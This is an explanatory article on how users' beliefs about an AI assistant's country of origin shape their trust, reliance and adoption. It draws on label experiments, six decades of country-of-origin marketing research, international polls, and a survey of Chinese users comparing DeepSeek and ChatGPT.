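# How perceived national origin affects trust in AI assistants' answers

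## What does it mean to trust an AI assistant because of the country it comes from?

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in everyday language. The most familiar is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI make competing assistants that people also use well outside China. An assistant's perceived national origin is the country a user believes it comes from. Researchers in psychology, marketing and political science study whether that belief changes how people judge the assistant's answers.

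Suppose two people ask an AI assistant whether a country needs some government surveillance to stay safe, and both get the same answer, word for word. One has read that an American company built the assistant, the other that a Chinese company did. If they treat the answer differently, nothing in the answer explains the difference. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) reports an experiment close to this case, in which 403 American adults each debated a new chatbot for three rounds. Some were told it was "DiscoveryAI" from an American company, and others that it was "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one. Both chatbots ran on the same model (the trained program that produces an assistant's replies), OpenAI's GPT-4o. The people who debated ZhengheAI therefore held a false belief about where it came from, and any effect the label had on them was an effect of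 that belief.

### What "origin" can refer to

An AI assistant's "country of origin" can mean several things, and they may not all point to the same country. It can mean the country where the company has its headquarters, or the one where engineers trained the model by adjusting its weights, the many numbers that determine its replies. If another firm then fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further on its own examples, it can mean the country where that happened. It can also mean the country where the model runs on servers, or the one whose law governs the company and the data users type in. These distinctions are unnecessary when one firm does all of this in its home country.

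An AI model's maker and host can be from different countries, as with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A Chinese company made the model, but Microsoft, an American company, manages it on its own cloud service and sells access to it there, according to Microsoft's catalogue page *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*. Microsoft can do this because the model is "open-weight", which Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* defines as meaning that anyone may download, use and modify the weights for free. In June 2026 Microsoft was also considering using a fine-tuned DeepSeek model in one of its own workplace products, as Axios reported in *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork* (2026). That model would have had a Chinese maker, an American adapter and an American host.

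People can also mistake an American assistant's answers for a Chinese assistant's. *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) relays a report that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Claude, the assistant of the American company Anthropic. If the accusation is right, some people who thought they were using a Chinese assistant were reading answers from Claude.

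Lawmakers who want to restrict foreign AI face an awkward choice between these meanings. The U.S. Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act*, introduced by Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters in June 2025, would steer federal agencies away from AI made by "foreign adversaries". The bill's definitions cover any company that has its domicile, headquarters or main place of business in an adversary country, or exists under that country's law. They also cover companies elsewhere if such owners hold at least 20 per cent of them, or direct or control them. These tests all concern the company, but according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government business, the worry behind the bill was that DeepSeek and others store American users' data in China. That worry is about where the servers are and which country has jurisdiction over the data. Running a DeepSeek model on Microsoft's servers would largely address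 it, but the model's developer would still fall under the bill's definitions. It is hard to say whether the bill would restrict such a model, because its proposed list covers AI that an adversary "produced or developed", while its exclusion applies to AI "provided by" an adversary's company.

Ordinary users see little evidence of where an AI assistant comes from beyond a brand name and perhaps a news story or a line of small print. They form a belief about its origin from these and react to that belief. Their reaction may not match how much the model's actual origin predicts about its answers. It can be strong when origin predicts little, or absent when origin would be a useful guide.

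### Whose nationality?

Many studies of "cross-cultural trust in AI" vary the nationality of the respondents rather than that of the AI. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (Zhang, Jing and Gu, 2026) asked 289 people in China and 288 in the United States how much they trusted robots and other physical AI devices, chatbots and other software, and various kinds of people. In both countries, respondents trusted AI less than family and close friends but more than strangers. The study did not specify a country for the AI, and its instructions gave both Chinese examples (DJI drones and the voice assistant Tmall Genie) and an American one (Apple's Siri). Chinese respondents may well have pictured Chinese products and Americans American ones, or both groups may have pictured the same products, and their answers don't show which.

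Liu and colleagues used the opposite design, varying the AI's nationality and keeping the users American. This isolates the effect of the label but doesn't show why Americans might rate a Chinese assistant lower. They might favour their own country's products in general. This would be a domestic advantage, meaning that users trust an assistant more, or use it more, because it comes from their own country. Or they might distrust China in particular and be at ease with an assistant from France. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run the experiment in China as well and add an assistant from a third country. Liu and colleagues did neither, for lack of money and time, and list both as future work.

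### Trust, reliance, persuasion and adoption

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean any of four things that need separate names. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of research on people who make decisions with AI help, describes trust as the attitude that a system will help its user when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is whether the user accepts, checks or rejects an answer. Persuasion is a change in the user's own opinion after the assistant makes its case. Willingness to adopt is the intention to start or keep using an assistant.

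An accountant who has used an assistant for a year may learn that its maker is Chinese and tell a colleague that he no longer trusts it. He may still paste its spreadsheet formulas into his files because they work, so he relies on it as much as before even though his trust has fallen. If his employer bans the product instead, he may stop using it the same day without changing his opinion of it. In that case only adoption has changed. He might also read the assistant's argument for a wealth tax, decide that its makers have an agenda, and still come away a little more in favour of the tax.

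Research has also found a split between trust and reliance. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students about help with coursework. The students thought highly of their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking foolish, and constantly used AI even though they thought poorly of it. One student, who called AI "terrible at math", explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Eight interviews are enough to show that this gap exists, but too few to show how common it is.

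Larger samples suggest that trust and reliance go together loosely. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment in which an AI system helped people check facts, participants' trust in the system correlated with their following its advice at r = .425. Differences in trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the differences in how often people followed the advice. That figure is uncertain because the same analysis gives negative correlations within the experiment's separate groups, which are hard to reconcile with a positive one overall. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." A questionnaire about trust will miss this kind of checking, which is a form of reliance.

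People can also be persuaded by an assistant they trust less. Before the debate, participants in Liu and colleagues' study rated the supposedly Chinese assistant as less benevolent and honest than the supposedly American one. After the debate, opinions in the two groups had moved towards the assistant's side by about the same amount, averaging roughly ten points on a 100-point scale of agreement. The experiment leaves reliance largely untested, though, because participants never had to rely on the assistant's answers. One of the two debate topics, for example, was whether social media makes people stupid, which has no correct answer for a user to accept or wrong one to reject.

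Measurements often fall between these categories. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision aids for industrial work, uses "intended reliance" to mean participants' stated willingness to rely on a system for later tasks. Participants are predicting their own behavior, which is closer to adoption than to accepting or rejecting a particular recommendation. Records of real conversations help only in part because, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), they show what people say next but not most of their private beliefs and later decisions.

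### Two kinds of trust

People can also trust an assistant in one respect and doubt it in another. Choung, David and Ross (2022), in *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, put eleven statements about "smart technologies" to 640 Americans and found two groups of statements that people tended to answer alike. The first group, which included "Smart technologies work well" and "Smart technologies are dependable", reflected what they called functionality trust, the belief that the technology is competent. The second reflected human-like trust, the belief that the technology is benevolent and honest, as a person can be. It included "Smart technologies care about our well-being" and "Smart technologies are truthful in their dealings".

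People who scored high on human-like trust usually scored high on functionality trust too (the correlation was .75), but a country label seems to shift only the first. When Liu and colleagues used the same scale, the Chinese label lowered human-like trust modestly and left functionality trust unchanged. This makes sense if people worry about whose side a rival country's assistant is on, since few doubt that a Chinese company can build a working program.

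Other researchers divide trust into "cognitive" trust, a reasoned judgement that an assistant is able and reliable, and "affective" (or "emotional") trust, a feeling of closeness or ease with it. Choung and colleagues connect functionality trust with cognitive trust and human-like trust with affective trust, but the two pairs match only roughly. Honesty belongs to human-like trust, yet a person can judge it without emotion, for example by reasoning that a company under Chinese law will slant its answers about Taiwan. In the questionnaire data in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), benevolence and integrity formed a dimension of their own, separate from affective trust, competence trust and perceived risk. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) likewise warns that earlier findings give no uniform mapping between how people perceive an assistant and the kind of trust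 they place in it. A result about "affective trust" is therefore weak evidence about whether people think an assistant is honest.

### Source cues and calibration

A source cue is information about who is speaking that people use to judge a message, either in place of its content or together with it. For example, someone who gets a letter about their pension looks at the letterhead before reading the figures. An origin label, which is a statement to the user that an assistant comes from a given country, is a source cue, and so is a name that sounds Chinese. Using such cues is reasonable, because most people who ask an assistant about a drug interaction or a point of tax law cannot check the answer themselves. A cue helps them to the extent that the source is a good guide to the quality of the answer.

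Calibration is the match between how much a user relies on an assistant and how often it is right on that kind of question. If an assistant gets nine in ten tax questions right but only half of questions about Chinese politics, a well-calibrated user accepts most of its answers about tax and checks its answers about politics. A user can fail by accepting wrong advice, which Raees and Papangelis call over-reliance, or by rejecting right advice, which they call under-reliance. They also set a stricter standard, under which users must tell good advice from bad case by case rather than match their reliance to the assistant's average accuracy. The choice between these standards affects how researchers measure calibration.

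For a user of the imaginary assistant, how much a country label changes his trust matters less than which answers he trusts more or less as a result. A "made in China" label could improve his calibration by prompting him to check the political answers. But if it also makes him reject the tax answers, he loses correct advice for no benefit. A "made in America" label on the same assistant might lead him to accept the political answers that are wrong.

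### What a survey can show, and what a label experiment can

A survey of a representative sample shows how widespread an opinion is and which opinions tend to occur together, but it is poor evidence of cause. People who say they distrust Chinese AI may distrust all AI, may never have tried any, or may be thinking of censorship, data storage and a trade dispute all at once, and their answer does not separate these possibilities. Choung and colleagues acknowledge that correlations like those in their own data cannot guarantee that trust causes people to take up a technology. They assumed that trusting a technology leads people to find it useful, but they cite another study that found support for the reverse, that finding it useful leads people to trust it. Surveys also record what people say about trust, which, as the graduate students showed, may be a poor guide to what they do.

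In a randomised label experiment, researchers give one assistant different labels and randomly assign which label each person sees. This makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and earlier experience, so a difference between them that is too large to be luck comes from the label. Comparing the two people in the opening example could not show this, since one of them might simply have been more suspicious. But the results of such an experiment apply narrowly. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of one description of a fictitious company on Americans who talked for a few minutes to a polite chatbot. The name changed along with the country, so their effects cannot be separated. The researchers also excluded 40 people who failed checks on whether they remembered what they had read, whereas users outside a laboratory may never notice a label. And since both groups talked to an American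 model, we cannot tell from the result how people would respond to the style and emphases of a real Chinese one.

A survey can find that most people in a country say they would not trust a Chinese assistant, while an experiment finds that the word "Chinese" hardly changes what they do with its answers. Both can be correct, because people's stated trust can differ from their behaviour. Behaviour is what matters for the user. Does believing that an assistant comes from a certain country change whether people accept, check or reject its answers, and if so, does the change reflect how often the assistant is right?

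## How do people use a product's country of origin when they judge it?

A country-of-origin effect is a change in how people judge a product caused by their belief about where it was made. Marketing researchers have studied this effect in ordinary goods for sixty years, and the label experiments on AI assistants take their basic design from this research. In an early demonstration, published in 1965, Robert Schooler showed Guatemalan students products that differed only in the country on the label. The students rated goods with Salvadoran or Costa Rican labels below goods with Guatemalan or Mexican ones, and Schooler attributed this to a poor general opinion of people from the lower-rated countries. Andéhn and Schouten (2016), in *The Country of Origin Effect*, name this experiment and a 1962 article by Ernst Dichter as the usual candidates for the start of the field.

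In 1982, Warren Bilkey and Erik Nes reviewed the existing studies and concluded that origin does affect judgements. They complained, however, that most of the studies told participants nothing about a product except its country. Someone who knows only that a radio comes from Mexico has to base their rating on what they think of Mexico. *Research on Country-of-Origin Perceptions* (Samiee, Leonidou and Katsikeas, 2024) reviewed 551 studies from 1962 to 2022. More than half of the studies from the 1980s and earlier used this "single-cue" design, compared with a fifth of those from the 2010s.

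### How large the effect is

In *A Meta-Analysis of Country-of-Origin Effects*, Peterson and Jolibert (1995) pooled 1,520 results from 69 studies. On average, a product's country of origin accounted for an estimated 30 per cent of the variation in people's judgements of its quality and reliability, but only 19 per cent of the variation in their intentions to buy it (omega-squared of .30 and .19).

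Those are large shares for one line on a label, and the design of the experiments explains part of them. The effect was larger when participants read a description than when they had the product in front of them, and larger when the country was the only information they had. Larger samples gave larger effects on average, which is evidence against the common suspicion that journals inflated the average by publishing small studies only when they found something striking.

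Verlegh and Steenkamp (1999), in *A review and meta-analysis of country-of-origin research*, found the same ordering four years later, with country of origin affecting perceived quality more than attitudes to the product or intentions to buy. Differences in economic development between countries accounted for much of the effect. Professional buyers for companies showed it as strongly as ordinary consumers. Verlegh adds in *The Psychology of Country-of-Origin Effects* that the effect shrinks when people have information besides the label, but they still rate identical products differently.

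If AI assistants follow the same pattern, a survey question about "Chinese AI" should produce a bigger gap in trust than a conversation with a working assistant, because the question gives people only a verbal description with a single cue, while the conversation lets them use the product.

### Guessing at quality and summing up experience

A buyer can see a television's size and price in the shop but not how long it will last. Han (1989) compared two models of how buyers use the country of origin to judge what they cannot see. In the halo model, a buyer who has never owned a Korean television uses an impression of Korea to infer how reliable the set is likely to be, and likes or dislikes the brand accordingly. In the summary model, a buyer who has owned several Korean sets has formed an opinion of Korean televisions from them, and that opinion directly shapes the buyer's attitude to a new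 Korean brand. Han found that the halo model fitted people who knew little about a country's products, while the summary model fitted people who knew them well.

The two accounts have different implications for accuracy, because a halo is a guess from a reputation that may have nothing to do with televisions, while a summary is based on evidence about past products, though that evidence may be out of date.

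Han's division has not held up entirely. Laroche and colleagues (2005) found that a country's image affected both beliefs about a product and the overall verdict on it, however familiar people were with the country's goods, and their combined model outperformed both of Han's. When a country's image consisted more of feelings than of beliefs, it influenced the overall verdict more than it influenced beliefs about the product. A person can therefore like a product less because of its country without thinking it works any worse.

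How people use country of origin also depends on how much they know about the product. Maheswaran (1994) gave experts and novices product descriptions containing strong, weak or ambiguous facts. When the facts were strong, experts relied on them, and the country did not affect their evaluation. But when the facts were ambiguous, experts remembered more of the product's strong points if it came from a well-regarded country. Novices rated the product higher if it came from a well-regarded country, whatever the facts.

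All of these studies treat the country as a fact about the product. Verlegh describes an experiment, run with Steenkamp and Meulenberg, in which people also used it to judge the credibility of the advertising. More than 700 German consumers saw advertisements for Dutch or Spanish tomatoes. Germans at the time had a low opinion of Dutch tomatoes, which they nicknamed "water bombs", and a better one of Spanish tomatoes. As expected, they preferred the Spanish tomatoes, and the gap was wider among people who were less involved with the advertisement. Among the more involved, stronger claims lowered people's opinion of the Dutch tomatoes but not of the Spanish ones. These readers seem to have treated the country as the source of the claims, and strong claims from a source they doubted made them more doubtful. Of the older experiments, this one is probably the closest to the case of an AI assistant,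 because an assistant's product consists largely of claims.

### Loyalty, resentment and admiration

Some buyers care about the country for reasons that have little to do with quality. Shimp and Sharma (1987) named one of these reasons consumer ethnocentrism, the belief that buying foreign goods is wrong because it harms the economy at home and puts people out of work. They measured it with the CETSCALE, a questionnaire of 17 statements. People with high scores rated foreign products worse and were more inclined to buy domestic ones. Scores were higher in regions and industries where foreign competition threatened jobs.

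Ethnocentrism is easy to confuse with national pride because both can lead people to buy domestic goods. Fischer, Zeugner-Roth and colleagues (2022), in *Pride and prejudice*, argue that proud buyers choose domestic goods to benefit their country, while ethnocentric buyers do so to prevent harm to it. Their three experiments and a survey of what people owned support this. Prompting people to focus on avoiding losses weakened the preference for domestic goods among the proud, and prompting them to focus on gains weakened it among the ethnocentric. They also note that in earlier research both preferences varied widely between products and countries and sometimes seemed to vanish. A preference for domestic cars in one country is therefore weak evidence of a preference for domestic software in another.

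Animosity is anger at one particular country. Klein, Ettenson and Morris (1998) studied it in China, where many people resented Japan over the war and economic disputes. The more animosity people felt, the less willing they were to buy Japanese goods, even when the researchers held constant ethnocentrism and people's judgement of the goods' quality. Someone could think a Japanese camera excellent and still refuse to buy it, and a questionnaire about quality alone would not detect this.

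Klein (2002) later showed that ethnocentrism affects choices between domestic and foreign products, while animosity affects choices between products from different foreign countries when the buyer resents one of those countries.

In other cases people prefer foreign goods to domestic ones, which researchers call consumer xenocentrism. Verlegh cites studies in which people in developing economies rated domestic products lower, and others in which Turkish and Indian consumers admired Western goods. One explanation comes from system justification theory in social psychology, which holds that members of a lower-status group may come to accept their lower rank. *Favoritism Toward Foreign and Domestic Brands* (Balabanis, Stathopoulou and Qiao, 2019) compared five explanations of brand preference among Chinese consumers, using well-known brands from 12 product categories. Three could explain only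 one kind of favouritism, usually toward domestic brands. Xenocentrism gave more consistent predictions for both domestic and foreign brands.

### When the domestic product is better

Xenocentrism, a preference for foreign goods, does no harm to buyers whose local goods are worse, so researchers have to know which product is better to test whether it leads people to choose badly. In *Consumer xenocentrism when domestic products are better*, Thoumrungroje, Diamantopoulos and Scherer (2024) had 579 Thai consumers each compare a Thai product with a foreign one from the same category. The foreign product outperformed the Thai one on a range of relevant attributes in one condition, and the Thai product was better in the other.

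Xenocentric and careful buyers will both choose a foreign product that is better than the Thai one. Their choices differ only when the Thai product is better, so only that condition can distinguish the two kinds of buyer.

The researchers tested whether xenocentrism works by making people less able to tell which product is better, and found that it partly does. Xenocentric consumers often failed to recognise that the Thai product was superior, but those who did recognise it still leaned towards the inferior foreign one. Better information, such as a clearer comparison chart, might therefore help buyers who don't realise the Thai product is better, but not those who already know.

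Researchers in the experiment could randomly assign people to a pair of products but not to a xenocentric outlook, so some other trait that goes with xenocentrism might explain part of the result. Participants also stated preferences rather than spending their own money. Still, the experiment is a useful model for research on AI because it is one of the few studies in the field with a built-in right answer.

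### Do buyers know the origin, and do they act on it?

Most country-of-origin experiments tell participants where a product comes from, but shoppers often don't know. Samiee, Shimp and Sharma (2005) tested how well American consumers could name the home countries of brands and found only modest accuracy. Many participants seemed to guess from the sound of the brand name. From this, they concluded that earlier research had overstated how much origin influences buyers. Balabanis and Diamantopoulos (2008) likewise found that consumers tended to assign brands to the wrong country, and that getting the country right made no difference to how they rated the brand.

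People are better at identifying the origin of famous brands. Verlegh asked 77 students in Rotterdam which country they associated with each of 15 of the world's most valuable brands, and the most common answer was correct for every brand. All 77 placed Microsoft in the United States, but only 33 placed Samsung in South Korea, and 30 thought it was Japanese.

However, a mistaken belief about a product's origin can have a strong effect of its own, according to research by Magnusson and colleagues (2011) that Andéhn and Schouten cite. The students who thought Samsung was Japanese could credit it with whatever they admired in Japanese electronics. Misidentification therefore undermines the claim that a product's actual origin affects sales, but not the claim that its perceived origin has an effect. Andéhn and Schouten add that people make many choices without conscious deliberation, so shoppers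 who say they ignored the country may be wrong.

The other objection is that origin may affect what people say they will buy more than what they actually buy. Of the 551 studies that Samiee and colleagues reviewed, about 35 per cent measured intention to buy or willingness to pay, and only 4.7 per cent measured actual purchases. They point out that experiments repeatedly find that origin affects what people intend to buy, yet very few shoppers interviewed just after a purchase say they considered it, and people all over the world keep buying imported goods. They consider this contradiction unresolved and think origin probably matters to certain groups of buyers rather than to everyone. The evidence is also weaker than the number of studies suggests, because nearly a third used students, a third used fictitious products, and only about a quarter reported representative samples.

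Balabanis and Siamagka (2017), in *Inconsistencies in the behavioural effects of consumer ethnocentrism*, asked 468 American consumers which brands they had bought in ten product categories. The answers, which relied on memory, covered 432 brands from 22 countries. Ethnocentrism affected purchases in the most expensive categories but not purchases of everyday convenience items. An earlier study they cite, Herche (1992), found that ethnocentrism explained 20 per cent of the variation in whether people owned domestic or foreign cars, after allowing for demographics, but only 5.4 per cent for personal computers. Balabanis and Siamagka suggest that people buy cheap items out of habit, while an expensive purchase makes them think about its effect on the economy.

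### Predictions for an AI assistant

Users of AI assistants have more reason to rely on country of origin than people buying a shirt do. A shopper can tug at the seams and will know after a few washes whether the shirt was well made, but a user may never learn that an answer was wrong. A single opinion about the country is also a poorer guide to an assistant than to a shirt, because the quality of an assistant's answers varies with the question.

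According to the halo account, people new to an assistant judge everything it tells them by its country's general reputation for technology. A good reputation would lead them to accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. Experience should correct their judgment, but only slowly when wrong answers look just like right ones.

The summary account predicts a different mistake. A programmer who has used a Chinese assistant for a year has good evidence about its code, because bad code tends to fail visibly. If that experience gives the programmer a good opinion of Chinese AI as a whole, they may also trust its answer to a question about Taiwan, even though working code is no evidence that the answer is accurate.

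The tomato experiment suggests that the effect of an assistant's national origin will depend on how closely people read its answers. If the assistant comes from a country they distrust, inattentive users would probably trust all its answers a little less. Attentive users may become more suspicious the more confident an answer is. This would help them resist propaganda but also make them doubt correct answers that are stated confidently.

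Ethnocentrism should affect only people who can choose a domestic assistant. It can favour ChatGPT in the United States and DeepSeek in China, but it gives users in countries without their own assistant no reason to prefer either. If the pattern in Balabanis and Siamagka's data carries over, ethnocentrism should also affect the choice of a costly subscription more than how people treat a single answer, because asking one more question is a minor decision.

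The animosity account predicts that people will avoid a rival country's assistant even while admitting that it works. The trust ratings in Liu and colleagues' experiment partly fit this prediction, since only human-like trust fell. For a user with no domestic option, animosity would determine the choice between the American and the Chinese assistant, which ethnocentrism could not do.

Xenocentrism would give foreign assistants an advantage over domestic ones. If a Thai company built an assistant that answered questions about Thai law better than any American one, some Thai users would not notice it was better, and others would notice but use an American assistant anyway. With assistants, people might fail to notice more often than they did in the product experiment, because they have no list of attributes to compare and would have to know Thai law to judge the answers.

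In these mechanisms, people mostly apply one opinion of a country to everything that comes from it. Roth and Romeo (1992) described a more specific mechanism, in which people are willing to buy a country's goods when its perceived strengths match the features that matter for that kind of product. If this applies to assistants, a user who thinks well of Chinese engineering and badly of Chinese censorship would accept a Chinese assistant's spreadsheet formula but check its account of the Tiananmen protests.

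## What do people say about AI from their own country and from others?

Opinion polls are the best evidence of how many people prefer AI from their own country, although many respondents may never have used an assistant from the countries they are asked about.

### Whose models people trust

Public First, a London consultancy, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Canada, Germany, Japan, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, and published the results in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, people trusted models from their own country most. *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) gives the overall scores, calculated as the percentage of people who trusted a country's models minus the percentage who distrusted them. Japan came first with +22, the United States second with +16, and China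 tenth with −8.

Neither article prints the question, so it is unclear whether respondents were judging a model's accuracy, its handling of their data or its country's government. A net score also doesn't show how many people hold a view. China would score −8 if 20 per cent trusted its models and 28 per cent distrusted them, or if 42 per cent trusted them and 50 per cent distrusted them. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because The Next Web describes China as drawing both strong trust and strong distrust.

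Public First did not poll in China, so China's score leaves out the people most likely to favour Chinese models, while Americans and Japanese may have raised their own countries' scores. But this can't explain much of the gap. If Americans had given their own models +60 and the other 14 countries had averaged +13, the overall American score would be only +16, assuming each country counted equally.

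Few people outside Japan can have used a Japanese assistant, so experience can hardly explain Japan's first place. It looks more like the halo that Han described, in which people who think well of Japan's cars and cameras extend that opinion to its AI. Some of the trust in domestic models must have a similar basis, because people whose country has no widely used assistant could only rate one they imagined. Others may have favored domestic models out of ethnocentrism, or because they expected a domestic model to know their language and laws better.

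The poll also found that 19 per cent of people outside the United States said they did not trust American models, but most of these people were using ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Gemini anyway. Their distrust may still affect what they type into these assistants or how often they check the answers, but the published figures don't cover this.

### Which country people think is ahead

Public First also asked which country leads in AI. In 11 of the 15 countries, more people chose China than the United States. The exceptions were Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*). The Next Web reports "a clear majority" for China in the 11 countries, but Chen's figure for Canada, Britain and France is "at least 40 per cent", so China may have led in some countries without a majority.

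Together, the two results suggest that many people think Chinese AI is very capable but don't trust it. This fits the split between functionality trust and human-like trust in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The poll is weaker evidence for that split, because the published totals don't show whether the people who think China is ahead are the same ones who distrust Chinese AI.

Polls of Americans in the same month disagree even on the simpler question of which country is ahead in AI. Public First found that 51 per cent put the United States ahead and 24 per cent put China ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, in which 36 per cent said China was more advanced and 12 per cent said the United States was.

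Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the United States or China was more advanced "when it comes to developing artificial intelligence (AI)". Respondents could also answer that the two were about equally advanced (18 per cent did) or that they were not sure (33 per cent). If Public First did not offer these options, that explains part of the disagreement between the polls, because an American who has no idea might guess the United States when pushed to choose. But extra options can only take people away from the other answers, and China's share was higher in Pew's poll than in Public First's, so the two organisations must also have reached different people or asked the question differently. A difference in how many respondents used chatbots would not explain the gap, since 36 per cent of both users and non-users told Pew that China was ahead.

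Pew's figures also suggest that people can call a country advanced in AI without meaning it as praise. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say it was very or extremely important for the United States to lead in AI (54 against 34 per cent), yet more Republicans thought China was ahead (30 per cent) than thought the United States was (17 per cent). Some of those who thought China was ahead were presumably alarmed by it.

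### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Pew's international surveys measure whether people trust a government, or the European Union, to regulate the use of AI effectively. News coverage often treats the results as evidence of trust in Chinese or American AI, but someone may think the EU is a good regulator without ever having used a European assistant.

For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and also surveyed Americans. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China (*Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 2025). A median of 55 per cent trusted their own country to do so, but the share ranged from 89 per cent in India to 22 per cent in Greece (*Trust in own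 country to regulate use of AI*). People do not automatically favour their own country, at least when the question is about government.

The next survey round seemed to put China ahead. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 countries, and The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people between February and June. In seven middle-income countries, a median of 43 per cent trusted China to regulate AI, against 35 per cent for the United States and 34 per cent for the EU. In *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN presents this as a general lead, though according to its summary the result comes from only 12 countries and regions.

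The figures for the two rounds come from different groups of countries, so they do not show a rise from 27 to 43 per cent. Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka were among the places where people trusted China most, and none of them was included in the 2025 figure.

General opinion of China may be enough to explain the result. Moira Fagan, a Pew researcher, said that views of China had become more favourable in many middle-income countries over the past year and that this probably contributed to trust in it as a regulator. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) found that opinion of China had improved and opinion of the United States had worsened across 20 countries. If people who have come to like China rate everything Chinese more highly, their answers about AI are weak evidence of what they think of AI itself.

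### Where the model runs

A person can also accept a Chinese model but object to Chinese servers. In 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, surveyed more than 1,000 users around the world. Jiang (2025), in *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek*, reports that 71 per cent of the American respondents and 87 per cent of those in the EU were willing to adopt Chinese models, but that more than half of all respondents would use them only on infrastructure outside China. If that also holds for the Americans alone, fewer than 21 per cent of them would use a Chinese model regardless of where it ran.

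The respondents were answering a survey from a company that ranks AI models, so they probably know more about these models than most people do, including that a model's maker and host can be in different countries. The survey therefore shows what informed users might accept. Someone who knows DeepSeek only as a phone app might answer differently.

Insisting on non-Chinese hosting is a sensible response to concern about where data goes. But moving the model doesn't change its weights, so it will give the same answers about Taiwan from a server in Virginia as from one in Hangzhou. Users who set this condition may have no doubts about the answers, or they may have overlooked that hosting doesn't change the answers.

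In the Public First poll, more than three-quarters of respondents said it was important for their data to stay in their own country. This wish isn't limited to people who worry about China. For a Brazilian or a Nigerian, it counts against ChatGPT as much as DeepSeek, and it gives people a reason to prefer a domestic assistant even if they think its answers are worse.

### DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China

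The evidence on Chinese users comes from smaller studies. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 adults in mainland China online between February and April 2025, all of whom had used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product in the previous three months. Each person rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT on the same statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements on cognitive trust covered, for example, whether the assistant handles complex tasks well, and those on affective trust covered whether the respondent would share their emotional state with it.

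DeepSeek scored higher than ChatGPT on both kinds of trust. Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores) was 0.13 for cognitive trust and 0.38 for affective trust. If scores follow a bell curve, one person's rating of DeepSeek would be higher than another's rating of ChatGPT about 54% of the time for cognitive trust and 61% for affective trust, where 50% would mean no difference.

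The gaps depended on people's institutional trust, which in this study means confidence in the government and the Communist Party, including how they handle AI. The table compares people one standard deviation below the average on this measure ("low") with people one standard deviation above it ("high").

| Average rating (1 to 5) | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust, everyone | 3.58 | 3.50 | 0.08 |
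| Cognitive trust, low institutional trust | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive trust, high institutional trust | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Affective trust, everyone | 3.44 | 3.18 | 0.26 |
| Affective trust, low institutional trust | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Affective trust, high institutional trust | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

Huang and colleagues explain this with what they call the institutional prism. Users can't inspect an AI system, so they judge it partly by the institutions around it. Someone who trusts the government transfers some of that trust to a domestic assistant that the government regulates. Institutional trust also affects how people interpret an assistant's behavior. When a Chinese assistant declines to discuss a political topic, a user who trusts the government may see a safety measure, while one who doesn't may see censorship and think better of the foreign assistant.

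The ratings fit the first part of this account better than the second. None of the statements about either assistant mentions refusals or filtered answers, so the study has no direct evidence of how people interpreted such responses. It also reached few people who strongly distrust the government. Institutional trust averaged 3.67 out of 5, which puts the "low" group at about 2.9, close to the neutral midpoint. This group showed almost no gap, but strongly distrustful people might well prefer ChatGPT.

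People with high institutional trust also gave ChatGPT higher ratings, though the Chinese government neither runs nor endorses it. Some people may be more trusting in general, or tick higher numbers on every question. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Beyond the machine*, found a similar link outside China when they surveyed 3,235 people in Britain and Japan in November 2024. In both countries, people who had more trust in the government, in university scientists and in other people also had more trust in AI. So the general link between trusting institutions and trusting AI doesn't depend on a Chinese style of government. The finding particular to the Wuhan study is that institutional trust went with a larger advantage for the domestic assistant.

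Perceived origin is only one of many possible causes of that advantage. DeepSeek and ChatGPT also differ in style and in their strengths in Chinese, and the questionnaire itself described DeepSeek as specialising in Chinese and multilingual text. ChatGPT is also harder to reach from China, where access restrictions lead many users to connect through a VPN (software that routes a connection through another country) or an unofficial copy of the service. One statement in the cognitive trust scale was that the assistant works accurately and reliably, "with few technical issues disrupting my workflow". A user whose VPN keeps failing would give ChatGPT a low mark on this even if all its answers were correct.

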